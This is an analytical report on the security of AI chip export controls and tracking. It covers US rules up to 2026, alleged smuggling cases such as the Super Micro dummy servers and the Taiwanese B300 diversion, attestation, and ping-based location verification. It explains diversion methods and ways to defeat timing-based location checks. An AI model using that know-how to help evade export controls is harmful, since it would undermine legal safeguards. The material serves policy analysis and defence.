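# Security of AI chip export controls and chip tracking against sabotage, tampering and insiders

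## What do chip controls and tracking protect, and who might attack them?

AI chip export controls are laws that let a government decide which foreign buyers may have the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence models. An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that is good at doing many simple multiplications at once. Manufacturers mount several of these chips, often eight, in a server, which is a computer that other machines reach over a network. A data centre is a building full of servers, with enough electricity, cooling and cabling for thousands of chips to work on one job. Chip tracking, which is newer than the controls, covers the methods a government or vendor uses to find out where the chips are after the sale and what people do with them.

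Controls and tracking both aim to prevent diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow. Governments chose to control chips largely because they can count them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms can be copied freely, while a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold. A handful of companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate chip manufacturing. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected. Frontier developers need these chips in bulk, sometimes more than 100,000 for one system.

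### From design file to data centre

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip and sends the layout as a data file to a foundry, the factory that prints it on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan is the main foundry. A packager then joins the silicon to its memory, seals it and tests it. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build the packaged chips into servers and sell them directly or through resellers. An operator then installs the servers in a data centre. The operator may be a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out GPU computing, so the chip's end user may be in another country and never see it.

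Each time chips change hands, someone new takes custody of them and someone writes a record that the next party has to trust. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that chip companies used to deal with this by sending employees to watch the production run and follow the crates to their destination. It calls the practice expensive and open to abuse, and the employees guarding the crates also had unusual access to them.

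### The US rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022. Those controls also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule that tightened them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, reports that the second rule added a licence requirement for some consumer GPUs and extended licensing to dozens more countries that the US government suspected of diverting chips.

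In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no one ever enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, is less well known but has lasted longer. It set out checks for foundries and packagers, which matter because a customer hiding its identity can have chips made to order as well as buy finished ones.

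Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, provided that they leave from the United States and the exporter meets certain conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to US customers. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave, though it may test only a sample that it chooses. The change may matter little in practice for now, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

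The latest change is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless all the entities involved are preapproved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

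The same rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to all five countries except Brazil, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. No law yet requires the chips themselves to be tracked. The Chip Security Act would, and by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet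 passed.

### Four layers that an attacker can go after

The controls in force so far rely mainly on licences and paperwork. An exporter states who the customer is, the customer states who its own customers are, and BIS checks what it can. According to CNAS, someone willing to lie can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the official blacklist. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule treats an exporter as knowing of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers. This improves on asking no questions, but it does nothing about a data centre that gives complete but false answers. To apply the exemption for US-owned companies, BIS also relies mostly on documents to establish ownership.

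Location tracking is meant to catch what the documents miss. The crudest method is to put a tracking device in the box. US authorities have secretly done this with chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device is of little further use once someone unpacks the servers. More ambitious schemes use the chip itself. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, favours timing the chip's replies to servers at known places and sending inspectors to investigate anything odd. According to the study, this should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

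On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that neoclouds outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a GPU's identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia had earlier presented it as an optional service that customers could install to spot faults and power spikes. Operators had no reason to cheat a tool used for that purpose, but they may have one now that it can support audits, and the software still runs on machines they control.

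Even an accurate location doesn't reveal who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The third layer is therefore monitoring of use, which covers who rents the chips, how much computing power they use, and perhaps what kind of job they run. At present, data centres do this mostly by checking their customers. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways for the hardware to report the amount of computing or the layout of a cluster without exposing the user's code or data, but treat them as open research.

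Remote shut-off goes further than the other controls. In one version, called offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, uses up the licence as it works, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. Functions built into AI hardware to report on or limit where and how people use it are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and one that stops a chip without a current authorisation is an off-switch. CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell licences that let them deactivate particular features remotely. TechSpot reports Nvidia's assurance that its Fleet Intelligence software only observes and cannot disable a GPU. A full off-switch for AI chips is therefore still mainly a proposal, though it has serious backers.

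### Firmware, keys and attestation

Tracking through the chip, hardware reporting of use and the off-switch all depend on a distant computer being able to identify the chip and tell whether anyone has altered it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a device. Vendors sign each genuine release with a signing key, a secret number that produces a signature nobody else can produce. A matching public number lets anyone check the signature but not forge it. The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip of its identity and the firmware it is running.

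Suppose an auditor wants to check chip 12. Her server sends it a fresh random number $n$, say 7391 (a real one would be far longer). The chip computes a short fingerprint $h$ of its firmware and sends back $n$, $h$ and the signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(n, h),$$

where $k$ is the secret key in chip 12's root of trust. The auditor checks $\sigma$ with the public key that the vendor recorded for chip 12 at the factory. She checks that $n$ is 7391, since an old number would mean that somebody had replayed a recording. Then she looks up $h$ in the vendor's list of genuine firmware. Nvidia uses such lists, under the name of reference integrity manifests, in the attestation service behind Fleet Intelligence.

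The auditor can also time the reply, which is the core of ping-based location verification. The challenge comes from a landmark, a trusted server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

A correct reply shows that something holding key $k$ answered just now and signed a report of approved firmware. It does not show who is renting the chip or what job it is running. The reply can be trusted only if the keys stay secret, and some keys are more valuable to a thief than others. Extracting $k$ lets a thief impersonate chip 12, while stealing the vendor's firmware signing key lets them make altered firmware pass as genuine on every chip that trusts that key, possibly an entire product line.

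### Who attacks, and with what access

The attackers worth separating differ less in skill than in what they can touch.

| Attacker | Access | Aim | Layer attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Orders through resellers and shell companies; holds the servers for a while | Get chips to a forbidden buyer before anyone notices | Licences and paperwork; location tracking where it exists |
| Dishonest operator | Runs the data centre, with physical possession, administrator rights and plenty of time | Move chips, or rent them to forbidden users, while appearing to comply | Location tracking, monitoring of use, shut-off |
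| Company insider | Customer files and shipping records; in a few posts, firmware code or signing keys | Money, or the service of a smuggler or a state | Paperwork; with the keys, all the technical layers |
| Official | Licence files, inspection reports, chip registries, perhaps the authority to order a shut-off | A bribe, a political favour or espionage | Paperwork, tracking records, shut-off |
| Hostile state | Hackers, hardware laboratories, recruited staff, influence over suppliers | Obtain chips for itself, or disable and discredit a rival's | All four |

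An insider here is anyone who misuses legitimate access, so operators and officials can be insiders as well as employees. A hostile state can also use cyber-sabotage and supply-chain tampering, which the other attackers mostly cannot. Cyber-sabotage is hacking meant to disable a system or falsify its data, rather than to steal information. Supply-chain tampering is altering a chip, server, firmware or update before it reaches its user.

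Dishonest operators are hard to defend against because most commercial security assumes that a device's owner wants the protection to work, or at least won't attack the device in a laboratory. Here the owner may be the attacker, and can buy spare chips to practise on. CNAS acknowledges that commercial hardware mechanisms are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and would need considerable hardening to do so. O'Gara and colleagues say the mechanisms should withstand attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors". No AI chip on sale should be assumed to meet that standard without public testing.

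One attack can also combine several rows of the table. A smuggler who cannot fake a chip's reply may find it cheaper to bribe the person who reads the replies, and a state can recruit sales staff as well as hack servers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials concluded a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. This is an allegation, not a court's finding.

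### Missed diversions and false alarms

Chip controls and tracking can fail by missing a diversion, so that a chip reaches a forbidden user while the records look normal. They can also fail by flagging or disabling a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Public debate is mostly about smuggling, and so about missed diversions, but false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections.

The share of a check's flags that are false depends on how many chips smugglers have diverted, even if the check's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a check covers 100,000 chips, roughly the number that Fleet Intelligence covers, and catches 90% of diverted chips but wrongly flags one lawful chip in a thousand. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) If smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the chips, the check flags 900 of them and 99 lawful ones, so about one flag in ten is false. If they have diverted only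 ten, it flags nine of them and about 100 lawful ones, so more than nine flags in ten are false.

How much a false flag matters depends on what follows it. Under the arrangement CSET prefers, a flag sends an inspector, so a mistake leads to an unnecessary visit. With an automatic off-switch, the same mistake could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computing before anyone has checked. Attackers can exploit both missed violations and false alarms. A smuggler needs the system to miss a violation, and might manage that by flooding it with false alarms until inspectors stop following them up. A hostile state might trigger false alarms if they would shut down a rival's lawful data centres.

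Much of the trade-off depends on how a regulator treats a chip that does not reply. The chip may be broken, unplugged, blocked by a badly configured firewall, or smuggled into China. Treating every silent chip as diverted would penalize many owners for ordinary faults, but if the regulator ignored silence, smugglers could evade tracking by unplugging the network cable.

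## How have chips been diverted, and what part did insiders play?

In the smuggling cases made public so far, the attackers exploited paperwork and people and did not tamper with the chips' electronics. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, notes that Taiwanese prosecutors allege that documents named one destination while the goods travelled to another, but allege no hacking or counterfeit hardware. In the largest American case, the defendants allegedly used fake servers with no working electronics to deceive inspectors. The cases are therefore little help in judging how well tracking or an off-switch would withstand a technical attack, but they are much more useful for judging how far a government can rely on companies to check their own customers.

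### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the account below is the prosecution's, and no court has tested it against Liaw or Chang.

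Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had buyers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly got past Super Micro's internal approval process with false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

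Press reports usually put the size of the case at $2.5 billion, which is what the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors haven't said that all of those servers went to China. Their firmest allegation is that at least $510 million worth, assembled in the United States, went there between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the total, and the amount actually diverted lies somewhere between the two figures. An FBI official spoke of a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth", which suggests an amount in the upper part of that range.

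Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. By then the real servers had allegedly gone, and the defendants had set out thousands of non-working dummies for the auditors to see. They used some of the dummies again in December for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification, a visit to check whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the dummies back into Super Micro's boxes. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

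AI Scroll's *Supermicro Co-Founder Indicted for Smuggling $2.5B in AI Chips to China* adds that one compliance auditor skipped the site visit and instead enjoyed entertainment that the buyer paid for. This claim may be unreliable, because the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention it and AI Scroll gets other details of the case wrong.

The department did not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme, or whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. Charges came about three months after the visit, so investigators may already have been watching. They had evidently read messages the defendants exchanged on encrypted apps.

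Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the buyer was OBON Corp., a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Quartz notes that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities have not publicly accused either. Alibaba denies doing business with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

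Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has been postponed to March 2027, but no official source has confirmed this yet.

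Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating. In August 2026, after an independent review, it said its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover Liaw, who resigned all his posts the day after his arrest, as Fortune (2026) reports. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

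### The 74 servers from Taiwan

The Taiwanese case is far smaller, but prosecutors have described it in enough detail to trace an order through each check. On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and people from several other companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Reports put the number of defendants at either eight or nine because one man faces only a separate charge over false invoices. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

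UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a Taiwanese news report, lists the checks the sale had to pass. Nvidia must first put the buyer on a whitelist. The buyer must state in writing who will use the servers and for what, and may not resell them. The Taiwanese and American offices of Nvidia and Super Micro review the sale. For an order of eight or more servers, sales and technical staff from both companies must also visit the site.

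Prosecutors allege that the trading company Flying Tiger Technology had help at nearly every stage. A Super Micro sales manager explained the review to Flying Tiger in advance so it could prepare the right papers, and asked the Nvidia manager to get the company an allocation. The head of Albatron, a listed distributor, had his company place the order and advance the money, so Super Micro never looked into where Flying Tiger's funds came from. A project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space, helped Flying Tiger pretend to be running a server room there.

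On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger declared that it would install the servers in Taiwan, and the inspection took place two days later. Flying Tiger showed a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease, and the site did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The Nvidia manager and one of the accused Super Micro managers took part in the inspection with colleagues whom The Next Web (2026) calls "unsuspecting". The Nvidia manager then told headquarters that the inspection was complete. Prosecutors say he also hid that the buyer lacked funds and that the money came from a company in mainland China, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

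Super Micro approved the sale, and the servers began to leave Taiwan in January 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia |
| 2 and 12 February | 24 | Through Indonesia |
| 11 April (leaving Japan) | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Declared for Japan |

Customs officers became suspicious of the last 56 servers and asked for a strategic-goods export permit. According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, the shipper applied for one with documents pasted together from pages of Super Micro's website, but the case came to light before he got an answer. The coast guard had already found his false export papers by accident while investigating a drug-smuggling case, UDN reports. Nvidia and Super Micro had approved the sale after their own reviews, although they had much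 more information about the buyer than customs or the coast guard did.

Flying Tiger's owners allegedly made about $21.2 million from the 74 servers after paying for them, or nearly $290,000 a server. The two Super Micro managers who helped them received far less, about $63,000 and $84,000. Prosecutors describe these sums as performance bonuses for completing the order, so by their account Super Micro rewarded the staff who helped deceive it. One of the two had not been part of the plan. He found out where the servers were going, hinted to his colleague that he knew, and took a share in return for keeping quiet.

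Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "core figure", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. They want leniency for Albatron's head, who confessed. They have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro themselves. Nvidia replied that its employees "have every incentive" to work with customers on compliance, but prosecutors describe Super Micro's sales staff as having a strong incentive to do the opposite.

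### Diversion without anyone inside the manufacturer

Some schemes needed no help from Nvidia or a server maker. Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-centred US investigation, led to what prosecutors call the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips bound for China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). His company, Hao Global, had virtually no assets. It bought chips from a North Carolina supplier using more than $50 million in wire transfers that investigators traced back to China. It then sent the chips abroad described as "adapter modules" and similar goods.

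Very basic checks failed here. A supplier sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips to a company with almost no assets, and the export papers described the goods as something else. Prosecutors did not accuse the supplier's staff of helping. They say they seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and stopped the export of about $100 million more. They have also charged two people in New York and Virginia with mislabelling chips for China.

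Other American charges follow the same pattern of brokers and misleading papers. In Florida, prosecutors accuse four people of conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another indictment, of three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that went to Malaysia. They accuse two of the men of falsely telling Super Micro that the servers would stay with the authorised end user, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Singapour : trois hommes inculpés dans une affaire de serveurs*.

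Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, is a harder case because its ownership is in doubt. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If they do, the customer identity check failed, and location tracking would not have helped. The suspicion came from reporters, trade records and the reported US intelligence finding about the company's former executive.

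Mint reports that press attention has extended to the personal relationships of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. These would matter for export controls only if one had given a customer easier access to chips or lighter checks, which would be a conflict of interest at the top of the company that vets the buyers. No prosecutor has publicly alleged this. Megaspeed, Nvidia and Beijing deny the allegations against them.

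The largest known leak may have been of dies made by TSMC, rather than finished Nvidia chips. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, before packaging. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a TSMC die inside. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order resembled Huawei's chip, and had alerted the US government. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS put it on its blacklist in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the total at more than two million dies, citing government sources.

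TSMC's vetting of its customer failed to catch the diversion, even though TSMC had the chip's design file, which most sellers lack for the products they sell. No prosecutor has publicly accused a TSMC employee of helping. A laboratory discovered the diversion by physically examining the finished product, and this discovery prompted the foundry rule of January 2025. Tracking Nvidia's and AMD's chips would not have caught the diversion, because Huawei designed this chip and would not have built tracking into it.

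### How many chips have got through?

C4ADS gives the most cautious count. It searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Both figures are minimums because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, which leaves out any that smugglers declared as something else, such as "adapter modules".

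The Super Micro case gives some idea of how much such a method misses. The two C4ADS totals come to about $15 million, while US prosecutors allege that one group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the average in the university purchases, $510 million would buy about 17,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of each server.

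Estimates of the whole trade can't rely on documents alone, so they are imprecise. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the low end suggests that smuggling is significant, but the range is too wide to support many other conclusions. US officials have alleged that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware reached China over several years. The Super Micro indictment alone could nearly account for that amount if most of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

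Nvidia has long played the problem down. Huang said he had seen no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and as late as December 2025 the company called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. It has softened its tone since the prosecutions began, though it still calls smuggling "a nonstarter". Its main argument, reported by Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, is that diverted servers soon lose their value because they get no official support or software updates. The lack of support may well inconvenience buyers, but The Next Web has reported B300 servers selling in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they expected the servers to become useless.

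### Why the inspections failed

The smugglers' use of a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers has received most of the attention, and it does show a real weakness. An inspector who checks only the stickers can't tell whether they are still on the original hardware. Even so, making thousands of convincing dummies takes money and a warehouse, so the August 2025 audit at least made the smuggling harder.

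In Taiwan, the inspection took place months before delivery, so the inspectors had no servers to count and were supposed to judge whether the site could house them. Any technician who asked how much electricity the room had should have seen that it could not power 130 servers. The party included technical staff who did not know about the plan, and apparently none of them objected. Perhaps they assumed that the senior people present had already checked.

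Those senior people were sales staff. Nvidia's and Super Micro's own procedure had them inspect a customer whose order would earn them money. That arrangement would probably work badly even with honest staff, because a salesperson who has to close a deal that week might carelessly accept a quotation in place of a lease, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell that carelessness from bribery. Prosecutors say that two of the inspectors were part of the conspiracy, so the inspection produced a false record that carried both companies' authority.

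Timing was a problem in both cases. Flying Tiger knew when the visit would be, and Sun and his fellow broker evidently did too, since they had time to relabel and repack the dummies before the Commerce officer arrived. This doesn't imply a leak, because inspectors often arrange visits with the company. An announced inspection can still catch a smuggler who lacks the time or money to prepare, but the people in the Super Micro case allegedly had plenty of both.

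### Would better checks have caught them?

The obvious alternative to relying on a sticker is to check each chip's signed identity. The inspector would switch on a server and request an attestation from each chip, which an empty box cannot produce. In the Super Micro warehouse, this test would have exposed the dummies within minutes if the inspector had insisted on power and a network connection and had tested enough machines. Nuclear inspectors have long had methods for choosing a sample size. A real chip in China responding on behalf of a dummy in Thailand would be harder to detect, so proposals add ping-based location verification.

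Signed identity would have helped much less in the other cases. Flying Tiger passed its inspection before it had any chips, so signatures would have helped only if someone had returned in February to request them. Hao Global's supplier might have recorded every chip correctly and still sold them to a shell company. And if Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, they would all produce genuine signatures. Signed identity replaces the sticker, but someone honest still has to request the signature and act on the result.

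Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald propose that accredited third-party auditors do the inspections, instead of people who earn a bonus on the sale. An auditor that approved a room without enough power for the chips would risk losing its accreditation. If exporters pick and pay the auditors, however, the auditors will have a reason to please them, and exporters will tend to hire the ones that find little. That pressure would mostly go away if BIS assigned auditors at random and exporters paid into a common fund.

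Auditors could still be bribed. A smuggler making $21.2 million in profit on 74 servers could offer an auditor many times what the Super Micro managers received. Two auditors from different firms would be considerably harder to bribe than one if neither knew in advance who the other would be. Financial auditing gives some reason to think outside auditors can help. Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024 over concerns about the company's internal controls, which gave outsiders a warning that the company's own staff had little reason to give. Prosecutors say the shipments nevertheless continued through the following year.

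Separating sales from compliance costs less, and any company could do it immediately. Sales staff would not join inspections or report the results to headquarters, and the company might hold back the bonus on a controlled sale until someone had verified, some months later, that the servers were still in place. Under that rule, the two managers in Taiwan would have received their bonuses only if the servers were still there months later.

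But the Super Micro indictment also shows the limits of separating compliance from sales. The company already had a separate compliance team, and the false records and the dummies were meant to deceive it. The orders that team was checking had the backing of a co-founder who sat on the board. A compliance officer needs a lot of courage to block such a sale, and probably needs to report to someone the founder cannot fire. Super Micro had also pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine to the Justice Department, although nobody accused its founders personally (Fortune, 2026).

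Whistleblower rewards give insiders a financial reason to report diversion. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people who report export violations to BIS. As introduced in 2025, the bill offered them 10% to 30% of the fines collected, along with protection from retaliation. The second Super Micro manager in Taiwan closely fits the kind of insider the bill is meant for. He discovered the diversion on his own, had done nothing wrong until then, and allegedly took money to stay silent. Under the 2025 terms, a fine equal to Flying Tiger's $21.2 million profit would have earned him at least $2.1 million, about 25 times the larger of the two bonuses.

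He might not have been able to count on the money, because the reward would come from fines that the US government collects, and neither a shell company like Hao Global nor a fugitive in Taiwan is likely to pay one. Rewards would therefore work best against schemes inside large, solvent companies. An insider's help is also most valuable in those schemes, so the bill seems well targeted, though narrower than its title suggests. It would also bring in mistaken and malicious tips, all of which BIS staff would have to read.

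### Who checks for the government?

BIS has few export control officers, the officials who carry out checks on the ground. CNAS researchers found in 2023 that a single officer was covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That figure is old, but the work has grown a lot since. The November 2026 rule alone gives the agency many more licences and reports to review. One officer visiting a warehouse in Thailand cannot test thousands of servers, and will depend heavily on what the host chooses to show.

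This shortage pushes the work back onto the companies, whose staff have the conflicts of interest described above. It also limits what technical tracking can achieve, because if software flags a hundred chips a week and BIS can follow up only three, smugglers will soon learn that a flag carries little risk.

There is no publicly documented case of a BIS employee helping to divert AI chips. The prosecutors' account of the December 2025 inspection suggests that the official was not complicit, because there would have been little reason to deceive a bribed official with dummy servers and lies. But the lack of known insider cases is weak evidence, because the agency is small and the diversion cases that are known came to light partly by luck. An official could sell the inspection schedule or influence over which licence applications get a second look, and the Taiwanese prices suggest that a smuggler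 could afford either. As companies come under closer scrutiny, officials may become easier to approach than company employees. Ordinary precautions would help, such as telling few people the date and place of a visit, sending inspectors in changing pairs, and logging who opens which licence file.

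## How does location verification work, and what can it show?

A valid signature shows which chip replied but not where it is, because a chip can sign a message in Shanghai as well as in Bangkok. Location verification therefore also measures how long the reply took. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed this for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The method came from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to check that providers kept their data in the promised country. A storage provider that cheats does so to save money, so it is unlikely to pay for special network links to hide it. Smugglers can earn far more from each server, so the storage results may not fully apply to chips.

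### From a delay to a distance

The chip's owner has to let the landmark's messages through the firewall, because most firewalls would block them. The landmark starts its clock as it sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The landmark does all the timing, so altering the chip's own clock would not change the measurement.

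If the whole exchange takes a time $T$, of which the chip spends $p$ on processing, and signals travel at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between chip and landmark satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,(T-p)}{2}.$$

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Suppose $T$ is 10 milliseconds (ms) and $p$ is 1 ms. The signal then spent 9 ms travelling, or 4.5 ms each way. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 900 km away. In a vacuum, light covers 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,350 km.

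The 900 km figure assumes that the signal travels through fibre all the way. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so an owner with such a link could keep the chip more than 900 km away and still answer in time. The 1,350 km limit holds whatever equipment the owner has. Brass and Aarne doubt that many smugglers would manage to exceed 900 km this way, partly because switching a signal between fibre and radio takes time.

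The verifier has to be just as careful with processing time, subtracting only the minimum that the chip needs. If the landmark subtracts 1 ms from a 10 ms round trip but the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in 0.2 ms, the signal had 9.8 ms to travel, and the chip could be 1,470 km away. If nobody knows the minimum, the safe choice is to subtract nothing and accept a limit of 1,500 km.

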